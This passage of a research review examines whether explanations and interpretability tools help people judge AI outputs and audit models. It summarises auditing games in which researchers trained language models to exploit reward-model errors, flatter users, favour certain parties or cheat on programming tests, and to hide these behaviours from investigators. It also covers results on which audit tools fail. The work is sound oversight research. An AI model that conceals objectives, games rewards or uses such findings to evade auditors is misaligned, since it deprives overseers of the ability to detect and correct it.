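Participants also rated their confidence after each problem, and neither the full trace nor the summary helped them notice which of their answers were doubtful. When one right and one wrong answer from the same person are picked at random, the chance that the person was more confident in the right one was 59% with the model's answer alone, 56% with the full trace and 59% with the summary (guessing would give 50%).

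People's descriptions of how they worked suggest why. About 35% of those with full traces and 28% of those with summaries said they used the chatbot as their main source of answers. Only 21% and 29%, respectively, said they worked out their own answer and then compared it with the model's reasoning. Others found the full traces too long, and one asked the chatbot to "dumb it down". People who said they planned and monitored their thinking more carefully when working with AI overestimated their scores slightly more, so a developer can't rely on users to report whether they are checking.

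### Visual puzzles and law questions

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*, found that the effects of explanations varied by task. Their first two experiments used puzzles in which a grid of shapes follows a hidden rule and the solver picks the missing panel from eight options. Participants in all three experiments were university students in science and engineering, who were paid for each right answer.

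In the first experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, then saw the model's answer, and then saw an explanation. They could revise their answer after seeing each one. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the model's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose when they saw the explanation (p=0.010). When the model was wrong, the students were right 33.7% of the time both before and after the explanation.

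In the second experiment, 20 students worked alone and four groups of 20 saw a model's answers, six right and four wrong. One group saw only the answers, one also saw a written explanation, one a heat map, and one the probability the model gave to each option. Students scored 24.6% alone and between 53.5% and 60.5% with the model's answers. Scores did not differ significantly between the four groups that saw the answers.

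Cohen and colleagues also measured error recovery, or rejecting the model's wrong answer and choosing the right one. This is harder than the task Palod and colleagues set, which only required people to say that an answer was wrong. Students recovered from 16.2% of errors with written explanations and 37.5% with probabilities.

With 20 students per group and four errors per student, these two figures amount to 13 and 30 corrections out of 80, too few to prove that probabilities more than double error-catching. The test across all four groups with a model gave p=0.055, which is suggestive but just above the usual 5% threshold.

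Even a significant difference would have had more than one possible cause. The answers with written explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general language model, while those with probabilities came from DCNet, a network trained on these puzzles. DCNet's mistakes may have been easier to correct. The comparison with probabilities also doesn't show that explanations were worse than the answer alone. Students shown probabilities accepted fewer right answers (75.8% compared with 84.2%), which offset more than half of their gain from correcting errors.

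In the third experiment, 80 other students answered ten law-school admission questions with help from ChatGPT-5. The model was again right on six and wrong on four. This time its explanations were clearly the most useful kind of help.

| What students saw | Right answers accepted | Errors corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and the model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
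| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students with the model's explanations were significantly more accurate than every other group (p<0.001), and were the only group to do better than the model itself, which was 60% accurate. No group worked without the model, so we don't know whether these students did better than they would have alone. The evidence on error recovery is less reliable than the evidence on accuracy. Cohen and colleagues report exactly the same test result for both, which is probably a copying mistake in one of them.

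Cohen and colleagues suggest that an explanation in words may help more with a verbal argument than with a pattern of shapes. A student can compare each step of the model's reasoning with the passage in front of her, but for the puzzles she has to translate the words back into shapes. The probabilities were also less useful for the law questions, because ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers. The expert explanations came from Bansal and colleagues, who had deliberately made the ones for wrong answers persuasive. But the tasks also differed in the model and the quality of its explanations, so the experiments can't show which difference mattered.

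The result for law questions is hard to reconcile with that of Fernandes and colleagues, who used similar questions and over nine times as many people per group but found no benefit from GPT-5's summaries. A summary of a reasoning trace may be less useful than an explanation written for a reader. The students also had more reason to check, since they earned money for right answers, while Fernandes and colleagues offered a bonus only for accurate self-assessment.

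The choice of questions could matter even more. All the evidence on error recovery in the law experiment comes from four wrong answers. If ChatGPT-5's explanations for two or three of them contained a visible mistake, students would have caught many errors, and four other questions might have given a very different result. A researcher would need many more wrong answers, preferably from several models, because adding participants wouldn't solve this problem.

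### Help for people who judge AI outputs

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) come closer to that in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, which uses 3,957 questions from eight datasets. The questions resemble decisions made by people who oversee AI systems, such as whether a model is being deceptive, an agent's plan is unsafe, or a factual claim is right. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid raters and took the most common answer among three raters for each question and kind of help.

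Raters worked either alone or with one of two kinds of AI assistance, both of which went well beyond explanation:

- **Candidate answers.** Anthropic's model Sonnet offered up to three possible answers, each with a short reason. They appeared in random order and without the model's confidence, so that raters wouldn't simply pick its favourite.
- **Subtasks.** Google's model Gemini divided the question into smaller ones. It filled in the answers it was confident about, which raters could edit, and left the rest to them. It then combined the results into a final answer for the rater to review.

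To see whether assistance helped people catch errors, the researchers compared raters' accuracy on questions that the same model had answered wrongly by itself.

| Assistance | Overall accuracy | Accuracy when the model was wrong | Change in accuracy when the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 61.7% (62.5% unassisted) | 20.6% (36.7% unassisted) | +7.3 points |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 64.5% (62.5% unassisted) | 21.8% (36.2% unassisted) | +11.5 points |

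Raters corrected far fewer of the model's errors with either kind of assistance. Their overall accuracy changed little because they also answered more questions correctly when the model was right. Going by the percentages, raters given candidate answers corrected about 220 fewer errors but got about 190 more of the other questions right. With subtasks, they corrected about 210 fewer errors but got about 290 more of the other questions right, which raised their overall accuracy by two points.

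The effect varied widely between tasks. Both kinds of assistance raised accuracy by over 30 points on a dataset about bias and fairness. Candidate answers lowered it by 26.3 points on one set of factual questions, where the assistant had no access to web search. When detailed plans were unsafe, raters were right 89.7% of the time without assistance, 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks. This drop is more worrying for oversight than the averages suggest, because the review is meant to stop unsafe plans.

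Showing people alternative answers did little to help them catch Sonnet's mistakes. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another of its candidates was right, only 11% of the raters who chose a candidate picked the right one on a dataset about deception, and 16% on one about values. The raters couldn't see which answer Sonnet preferred, so they weren't just following its ranking. Perhaps its reasons for that answer were more convincing. Dividing the work into subtasks often left people little to do. On questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtask answers, so most raters were reviewing its work instead of contributing their own.

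Shi and colleagues describe these as observational comparisons and don't claim that the assistance caused the differences. Each kind of assistance also came from a different model, so their results can't show which method is better. Raters saw candidate answers and filled-in subtasks as well as reasons, so the results also can't show how much of the drop in errors caught was due to the reasons.

The unassisted judgements were useful because people and models made different mistakes. Sonnet alone was right on 65.3% of questions, and unassisted raters were right on another 12.7% that it got wrong. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would score 78.0%. The researchers tried many automatic rules for choosing between the human and the model, mostly based on how confident each was. Even when they picked the best rule for each setup after seeing the results, the average score was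 0.3 points below that of the human or the model alone, whichever was better.

Shi and colleagues suggest giving raters evidence without the model's verdict, or asking raters for their own judgement before showing them any advice. They cite an experiment by Jain and colleagues in which fact-checkers relied on AI more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence but not the model's conclusion. The evidence for asking for a judgement first is mixed, since it appeared to help people judge apartment prices but not heart sounds.

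## Do interpretability tools help investigators find hidden behaviour in language models?

The raters in the study by Shi and colleagues judged one output at a time. Checking a whole language model before release is harder, because a bad behaviour may appear in only a few kinds of conversation and the investigator may not know what to look for. White-box tools might help by showing what the model represents internally as well as what it writes.

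Researchers test this with auditing games. They train a behaviour into a model, much as others planted defects in image classifiers, and see whether investigators can find it without being told what it is.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues, describes such a game with human investigators. The hidden objective came from the way chatbots learn from human feedback. A second model, the reward model, learns to imitate human ratings and scores the chatbot's responses. Training then makes the chatbot more likely to give responses that score well. If the reward model makes systematic mistakes, the chatbot can learn to exploit them.

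The researchers invented 52 such mistakes. One was that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even for an omelette. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, on documents that presented all 52 as fact, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five. Those five had nothing in common with the 47 except that the documents described them all as ways to score highly, so the researchers concluded that the model had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models. They also trained it never to admit to this objective.

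Four teams then investigated the model, with different levels of access to it and its training data. After some open-ended exploration, each team learned of one of the 52 behaviours. It then had to explain that behaviour's cause and list the model's other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the training data, failed.

Ordinary prompting gave the teams some hints. The model rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When investigators started its answer with a private note about what not to mention, the model sometimes continued with a reminder to avoid discussing reward models. But the teams made their breakthrough when they found the few training documents about the 52 mistakes. They could then read the list or ask the model to tell them everything about the mistakes.

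### What the sparse autoencoder contributed

The best-performing team found those documents after one researcher had worked for 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder. A language model's individual neurons rarely correspond to ideas that people recognise. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few recurring patterns:

$$\mathbf{a} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

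Here $\mathbf{a}$ holds the activations at one point in the text, $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a pattern and $f_i$ is its strength. Training keeps all but a few of the strengths at zero at any one point. Researchers call these patterns features, meaning features of the model's internal state, not of its input. They work out what a feature stands for by reading the passages where it is strongest.

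The winning researcher gave the model sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active features. One feature activated most strongly on training documents about reward models' mistakes.

The team's success is not evidence that it needed a white-box tool. A semantic search, which ranks documents by how close they are in meaning to a query, found the crucial documents equally well from the same sentence. Anthropic's researchers first thought that the tool had extracted knowledge the model was concealing, but then noticed that the sentence and the documents were both about AI systems behaving badly.

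The sparse autoencoder did better when the researchers started from a symptom. Semantic search for the chocolate omelette recipe returned only other recipes. But while the model wrote the recipe, features about reward models' mistakes were active alongside those about cooking. The researchers turned the features about mistakes on and off and found that they caused the model to add the chocolate. This is better evidence for the tool, although the researchers already knew the cause they were looking for.

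The game can't show how much any one tool helped, because the teams differed in members and ideas as well as access. If one team was going to fail for an unrelated reason, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team without the training data. The teams couldn't play again with different tools because they knew the answer. The researchers advise against drawing strong conclusions from comparing the teams. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which used ten models to study deliberate underperformance on tests, had only one team of investigators and so could not estimate detection rates.

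### AI agents in the investigator's seat

An AI agent can play the same game many times without remembering earlier runs, so researchers can give it a tool in some runs and not others and compare the success rates. When Anthropic tried this on the hidden-objective game in 2025, a single agent solved it 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and semantic search were key to solving the game. But the researchers had used this game to develop the agent, so it may do worse on others.

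Results with agents are only indirect evidence of how well a tool would help people. Anthropic's agents fixated on early hypotheses, as people do, but they also lost track of long investigations in ways that a person wouldn't. An agent may ignore a tool that an experienced researcher would use well, or read through output that would exhaust a person. The same problem arises when researchers screen explanations with simulated users.

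### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 14 hidden behaviours into copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. One copy flatters every user, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback.

Sheshadri and colleagues trained four models for each behaviour, 56 in all, by combining two ways of instilling it with two ways of teaching the model to conceal it. To instil a behaviour, they trained the model on either 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or 40,000 invented documents that described the model behaving this way. They report that models trained on documents then admitted to the behaviour on about 51% of test prompts, and models trained on conversations on about 9%. They therefore trained the models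 to imitate evasive answers. For half of the models they used a stronger method, KTO, which also uses the original admissions as examples of what not to write.

The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, another small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had an extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran each configuration 16 times on each target model, which made 896 runs per configuration.

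Three of the tools changed how the agent could prompt the model. Text completion made the model continue raw text outside the chat format. User sampling made it write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Prefilling made it start its reply with words the agent chose. The researchers tested two versions of each tool. In the plain version, the agent wrote every prompt. In the other, a helper model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at once.

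| What the agent had besides chat | Hidden behaviour found |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion with varied prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling with varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with varied prompts | 51.6% |
| The plain versions of these three tools | 34.5–35.0% |
| Conversations collected by Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

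The three best tools were all black-box. Varied prompts improved the results by about 17 to 23 points over the plain versions, so how a tool was set up mattered more than the kind of access it gave.

User sampling worked especially well on the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers. When the agent made the model write users' messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies and found the bias in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the versions without KTO. None of the white-box tools helped with this behaviour.

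### Success depended on how the researchers trained the model

Averaged over all the tools, the agent found 51.3% of behaviours in the easiest group of models, trained on documents and without KTO, and 22.2% in the hardest group, trained on conversations and with KTO. The five white-box tools helped only in the easiest group.

| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned to conceal it | Average with white-box tools, compared with chat alone |
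|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | 46.9% against 40.2% |
| Conversations | Imitation | Within one point |
| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points lower |
| Conversations | KTO | 3.8 points lower |

The black-box tools' advantage also came mostly from models trained on documents. On those models, text completion with varied prompts succeeded in more than 80% of runs, with or without KTO. This may be because a model trained on reports about itself tends to produce such reports when it continues raw text. In the hardest group, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which group is most like a real model with a hidden behaviour, so a tool that works on only one of them may be useless in practice.

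Sparse autoencoders helped little in any group, though they helped with one model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found this scepticism in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 when it could see features related to AI governance. With either of two black-box tools that used varied prompts, it found it in 15 of 16. The researchers had tuned their tools on 12 models, including this one, so the sparse autoencoder may have done better here than it would on a new model.

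But the test also restricted how the agent could use the sparse autoencoder. The agent received a fixed list of features from 50 generic prompts and couldn't check which features were active during a suspicious response. Checking this was the most useful way to use the tool on the chocolate recipe, so AuditBench is only weak evidence against using it that way.

### Good evidence that the agent did not use

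Sheshadri and colleagues also checked whether each tool's output contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. Some tools that did well on this check did not help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

Agents often neglected the tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. When prefilling, agents often chose openings that the model would probably have written anyway.

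Tools could also distract the agent from methods that worked. When the agent had Petri's conversations to read, it questioned the target model about a third as often. It got better at finding a model that deferred to users' mistakes (41 of 64 runs, compared with 17) but worse at finding one that withheld information to protect animals (37 of 64, compared with 60). Steering towards honesty made models claim faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads.

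Finally, the agent could see the right evidence and still not think of the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the given tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. People had the same difficulty with the oracle maps in the study by Im and colleagues.

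The agent's limitations may explain part of this gap. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap could narrow as agents improve, and an expert might recognise the programming clue immediately.

### When asking the model would have been enough

A white-box tool can seem useful even when asking the model would have worked just as well. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the elicitation confounder and designed a test to remove it. They trained 720 copies of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, to make yes-or-no decisions about buying cars, choosing films or breaking a safety policy. Each case had ten fields, such as a car's colour or an action's estimated risk, and each model followed a hidden rule based on one to four of them.

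A third of the models learned to explain their decisions truthfully, and a third learned to give a false explanation that named only irrelevant fields. The rest were not trained to explain their decisions. The investigator, again a language model, saw ten cases with the target model's decisions and wrote down its guess at the rule. Another model then applied that rule to 90 new cases.

Let $D$ be the ten examples, $V$ the model's own explanation, $X$ a new case and $Y$ the model's decision on it. Zhong and colleagues prove that adding the output of a white-box tool, $W$, can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most

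$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

where $I$ measures how much $W$ reveals about $Y$ to someone who already has $D$, $V$ and $X$. If the explanation states the full rule, it already settles every decision, so $I$ is zero and no white-box tool can add anything.

| What the investigator had besides the ten examples | No training in explanation | Truthful explanations | False explanations |
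|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Asking the models to explain themselves worked better than any other method when their explanations were truthful, but made results slightly worse when they were false. In the latter case, the two feature-attribution methods, gradient attribution and relevance patching, gave the best results of the white-box tools. Gradient attribution applies the gradient method from the saliency-map studies to fields instead of pixels, and relevance patching refines it. None of the other methods in the table improved on the examples alone by more than half a point.

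Zhong and colleagues attribute the difference to what the scores measure. Whether a field was part of the hidden rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but about 2% or less for sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which translates activations from the middle of the network into words. The logit lens's scores depended mostly on which field was being scored, whether or not the model used that field to decide.

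The gains from attribution were still modest. It helped investigators identify the right fields much more than the exact thresholds, so they often knew which fields the rule used but could not apply it. When the rule used four fields, every method scored between about 57% and 61%, not far above guessing. A simple program that searched for decision rules consistent with the ten examples scored 77.1% on models without training in explanation and 78.5% on models with false explanations, almost as high as relevance patching. However, the program had the form of the rule built in, and an investigator of a real model would not know that form. Real behaviours are also rarely as simple as a rule about ten labelled fields.

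### Behaviour that nobody planted

A behaviour that researchers train in may leave clearer traces than one that arises by itself. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, therefore collected unexpected behaviour mostly from real conversations with chatbots and ran experiments to find its causes. In one case, the model Gemma 3 27B explained a program with the function `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 responses, it said that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns numbers from 2 to 9, when it actually returns numbers from 2 to 11. After an AI agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made this mistake in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had caused it.

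The researchers drew claims to test from thousands of such experiments. Each claim was that a particular edit to the prompt would change how often a behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points and as false if it had changed it by at most 15, and left out the cases in between.

Another AI agent then estimated the probability that each claim was true. It saw either the transcript alone or the transcript plus a white-box tool, which it could use up to five times. One tool was a sparse autoencoder. The others were an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations, and a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words. The score, AUROC, is the chance that the agent gives a higher probability to a random true claim than to a random false one. On 1,294 claims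 about Gemma, the results were:

| What the agent saw | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on reading the transcript, and two of them made Gemini perform considerably worse. Karvonen and colleagues also found no benefit with a second target model, with more or fewer tool calls, or after an AI agent had spent a night trying to improve the prompts.

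The agent did take the tools into account. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the natural-language autoencoder helped with the `randomNum` case by describing the model as probably generating a number between min and max. But other outputs misled the agent. In one case, Gemma looked up a streaming channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned, because it had copied the name from the default setting of another of its tools. The agent had spotted this when it had only the transcript, but the descriptions from the interpretability tools suggested that Gemma was thinking of famous streamers.

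Karvonen and colleagues think that the tools failed because they list what the model represents but not what causes what. The natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the causal link for only 3 of 479 true claims, and its weaker clues mostly repeated information already in the transcript. Using the autoencoder also made the agent more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect, which lowered its accuracy on true claims from 73% to 63% and raised it on false claims from 74% to 81%.

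They contrast this with models that researchers have trained to misbehave, where a concept that appears nowhere in the conversation can reveal the hidden behaviour. In the `randomNum` case, no concept was out of place because the cause was in the prompt. This difference could plausibly explain why tools do better in auditing games, but Karvonen and colleagues overstate the tools' success when they write of clear benefits, since sparse autoencoders hardly helped the agents in AuditBench.

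This experiment also gave the agent a behaviour and a possible cause, so it didn't test whether tools help an investigator notice a behaviour or think of a cause. Karvonen and colleagues argue that thinking of causes is often the easier part. They described four puzzling behaviours whose causes researchers had found with the natural-language autoencoder, and asked two older Claude models to guess the causes from the descriptions alone. For each behaviour, the right cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time.

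The rules barred the agent from editing the prompt or changing the model's activations, since either would have come close to running the experiment whose result it had to predict. This ruled out the most convincing use of the sparse autoencoder in the hidden-objective study, where researchers switched features on and off to learn why the model added chocolate. An investigator with full access to a model could switch features on and off too, or edit the prompt. She would most need a tool's output when no edit can answer her question, for example when she suspects that a model behaved well only because it had recognised a test without saying so.

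## Why explanation quality is hard to measure with human participants

Researchers can run an AI agent through the same investigation hundreds of times, but tests with people are slow and expensive, and few papers on explanations include them. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers and preprints on explainable AI. Only 253 had a term such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback" in the title or abstract. The team read the 237 of these that were on topic and found that 128, or 0.7% of the original 18,254, had tested an explanation on people.

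The true share is probably higher. The search looked for "human" or "user" shortly before words such as "experiment", "test" or "interview", but not "study", so it could miss a paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study". Suh and colleagues note that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7%. They also cite a survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one in five had tested with users. By any of these counts, most papers on explanations contain no evidence that the explanations help people.

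Many of the existing tests are weak, and even a careful experiment can mislead. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part. Some researchers just asked people "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?", and others compared their explanation with an obviously bad one.

### The explanation people prefer may not be the one that helps

It is easy to ask people which explanation they like, or to have them guess the model's output. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether these measures favour the same explanation as a real decision task does. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals, each with a question such as whether fat made up at least 30% of the nutrients. A simulated AI answered correctly 75% of the time. It explained half of its answers by showing four similar meals,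 and the other half by listing the ingredients it had recognised.

In the proxy task, 183 people were told the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the real task, 65 others saw the AI's answer with its explanation and judged the fat content themselves.

| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: people who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Proxy task: AI's answers predicted correctly | 64% | 64% |
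| Real task: people who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Real task: accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real task: accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People in the real task preferred the ingredient list, although they caught significantly fewer errors with it (p=0.01). People predicted the AI's answers equally well with both explanations, so measuring their predictions did not reveal the difference in errors caught.

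Buçinca and colleagues think preferences reversed because the proxy task forces people to study the explanation, while in the real task they can skip it and accept the answer. They found some support for this when 11 other people did the real task while thinking aloud. Eight of them preferred explanations that showed similar meals, as people had in the proxy task. If thinking aloud made them study the explanations more closely, asking people to do it may change the behaviour researchers want to observe. But 11 people, mostly graduate students, are too few to establish this. Only people in the proxy task knew the true fat content, so attention may not be the only cause of the reversal between the two main tasks.

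### Predicting a model and knowing its weaknesses

Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) argue in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* that predicting a model's outputs is too hard to be a good test of understanding. A person may learn that certain words make a model more likely to label a hotel review as fake but still be unable to work out how all the words in a review combine to determine its output.

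They therefore gave 173 people two tasks with models that detect fake hotel reviews. Participants first guessed the model's label. They then edited the review to make the model less confident in that label, without changing what the review said about the stay. During practice they saw explanations and could watch the model respond to each edit. In the test rounds the explanations were gone. These are the results for BERT, a neural network that the researchers had trained for this task:

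| Explanation during practice | Labels guessed correctly | Test reviews edited until the label changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% |
| Word weights from a simpler model | 60.5% | 21.3% |
| Word weights and a list of cue words | 55.7% | 31.6% |

The last two explanations came from a linear model trained to imitate BERT. The list gave the 20 words that the linear model associated most strongly with each label. None of the explanations significantly improved people's guesses, but people who had seen the list managed to change BERT's label far more often than people who had seen no explanation. Testing only the guesses would have missed that the list taught people something real about BERT.

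The guessing test was also imprecise, with about 25 people per group. For the word weights without the list, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.0 points to a gain of 8.8. Editing is itself a proxy task. Someone who wants to know how fraudsters could get past a review filter needs this skill, but a moderator needs to recognise reviews that the filter has misjudged, which Arora and colleagues did not test.

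### Scores that a computer can calculate

Many researchers avoid the problem by scoring explanations automatically. For images, a common score measures how well the highlighted region $H$ matches a box $B$ that a person has drawn around the object:

$$\text{overlap score} = \frac{\text{area}(H \cap B)}{\text{area}(H \cup B)}$$

The score is 1 if the two regions coincide and 0 if they do not overlap. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen tested whether maps with better scores help people more in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*. They showed 320 lay people photographs with a classifier's label and confidence, and asked whether each label was right. Some participants also saw a map from Grad-CAM or from extremal perturbation, which searches for the parts of an image that best support the label.

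The overlap score and two similar scores were almost unrelated to how often people judged an image correctly. The highest correlation was 0.22, for Grad-CAM on everyday photographs. The other combinations of map and photo type had correlations between −0.12 and 0.07.

This is weaker evidence against the scores than it seems. Going by the number of participants, only about two people judged each image with each kind of map, so an image's accuracy was usually 0%, 50% or 100%. Figures this noisy would correlate weakly even with a good score. The researchers also included only images that the classifier had labelled correctly in the correlations, so we don't know whether maps with high scores help people reject wrong labels. There is reason to doubt it, because a map can outline a dog perfectly without helping anyone decide whether it is a Gordon setter.

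The same experiment shows how much a result can depend on the choice of test cases:

| What people saw with the label and confidence | Accuracy on everyday photographs | Accuracy on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Outline of the main object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

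On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with extremal perturbation or similar images than with the confidence alone. The small drop with Grad-CAM was not significant. But a third of these photographs were adversarial, meaning altered almost invisibly to make the classifier fail. When Nguyen and colleagues excluded those and weighted the remaining dogs by how often each kind of case occurs in the dataset, people with similar images scored 82.9%, more than any other group and more than the classifier alone (81.1%). Whether similar images seem to help or harm therefore depends on how many altered photographs one expects.

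### Placebo explanations

In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, a separate program outlined the main object without using the classifier. The outline was therefore a placebo, like the random features shown to the fraud analysts, and people did about as well with it as with the real maps.

In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) used placebo explanations in an experiment where 1,058 people guessed ages from photographs of faces. All groups shown predictions got them from the same model, so only the presentation varied. One group saw that model's own saliency maps, which mostly highlighted the eyes and wrinkles. Another saw maps from a faulty model that had learned to use the brightness of the background. A third saw random blotches near the edge of the picture. For a fourth group, the researchers left out the maps and introduced the model as a fallible teammate called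 Pat.

| What people saw | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 |
| Prediction | 8.4 |
| Prediction and real map | 8.0 |
| Prediction and faulty model's map | 8.5 |
| Prediction and random map | 8.7 |
| Prediction from "Pat" | 8.0 |

The predictions helped, but the groups that saw them did not differ significantly from each other. People given real maps did no better than people who met Pat. The bad maps did not put people off the model either. Participants rated how reasonable the explanations seemed at 5.4 out of 7 for the real maps, 5.1 for the faulty model's maps and 4.7 for the random ones. One person wrote that the model "did a poor job recognizing face or features" but accepted it because the ages sounded mostly right.

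Chu and colleagues' results make it unlikely that real maps help much more than random ones, but a modest benefit is still possible. The errors fall in the order we would expect if accurate maps helped a little. People were 0.7 years closer with real maps than with random ones, but the reported intervals imply a margin of error of at least 0.7 years on that difference. The study was planned to detect differences of one year.

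### When an explanation does not help

If a heat map makes no difference to how well participants do a task, the map may have misrepresented the model, participants may not have known how to read it, or the task may have been one that a heat map couldn't help with. Most experiments can't distinguish between these possibilities, because nobody knows how accurate the explanations were.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) solved this by inventing both the data and the AI. Participants saw wavy lines and predicted whether the AI would put each in class A or class B. The AI's answer depended on one short stretch of the line, which contained a peak for class A and a valley for class B. The rest of the line had random peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants needed a heat map to find the right stretch. The researchers shifted the heat map's highlight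 sideways so it covered only part of that stretch. Each of the 200 participants practised on 20 lines with feedback and then predicted 20 more without it.

| Share of the highlight in the right place | Predictions correct | People who could state the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. People learned almost nothing when the highlight was 70% in the right place, although the same kind of explanation clearly helped some people when it was accurate. A researcher who tested only the 70% version might have wrongly concluded that heat maps are useless for this task.

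Even with perfect heat maps, only 23 of 51 people predicted at least 80% of the answers, and many of the rest were close to guessing. When asked what the AI looked for, some participants described only the coloured area, not the line underneath. They probably hadn't understood how to read the display. People had the same difficulty with the oracle maps in the study by Im and colleagues.

Baer and colleagues chose abstract lines so that people could not rely on what they already knew. Photographs make this harder to prevent. Nguyen and colleagues found that people often judged a label correctly even when the map missed the object, presumably because they could see the object themselves.

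A nonsignificant result also doesn't show that there was no effect. Before collecting data, Baer and colleagues decided that a loss of ten percentage points, or two more mistakes in 20, would be large enough to matter. They then tested whether they could rule out a loss that big. For the step from 100% to 85%, they could neither confirm a loss nor rule out a large one, because the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7.

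They did rule out a ten-point loss for the step from 70% to 55%, and they suggest that further inaccuracy makes little difference below some threshold. But people at 70% were only 4.4 points above guessing, so their accuracy could hardly have fallen by ten points. This part of the result may only reflect how close they already were to guessing.

People's own ratings would not have revealed much of this. In the group with perfect heat maps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, but so did 37% of the group with the least accurate heat maps, where predictions were barely better than guesses.

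### Explanations that people do not read

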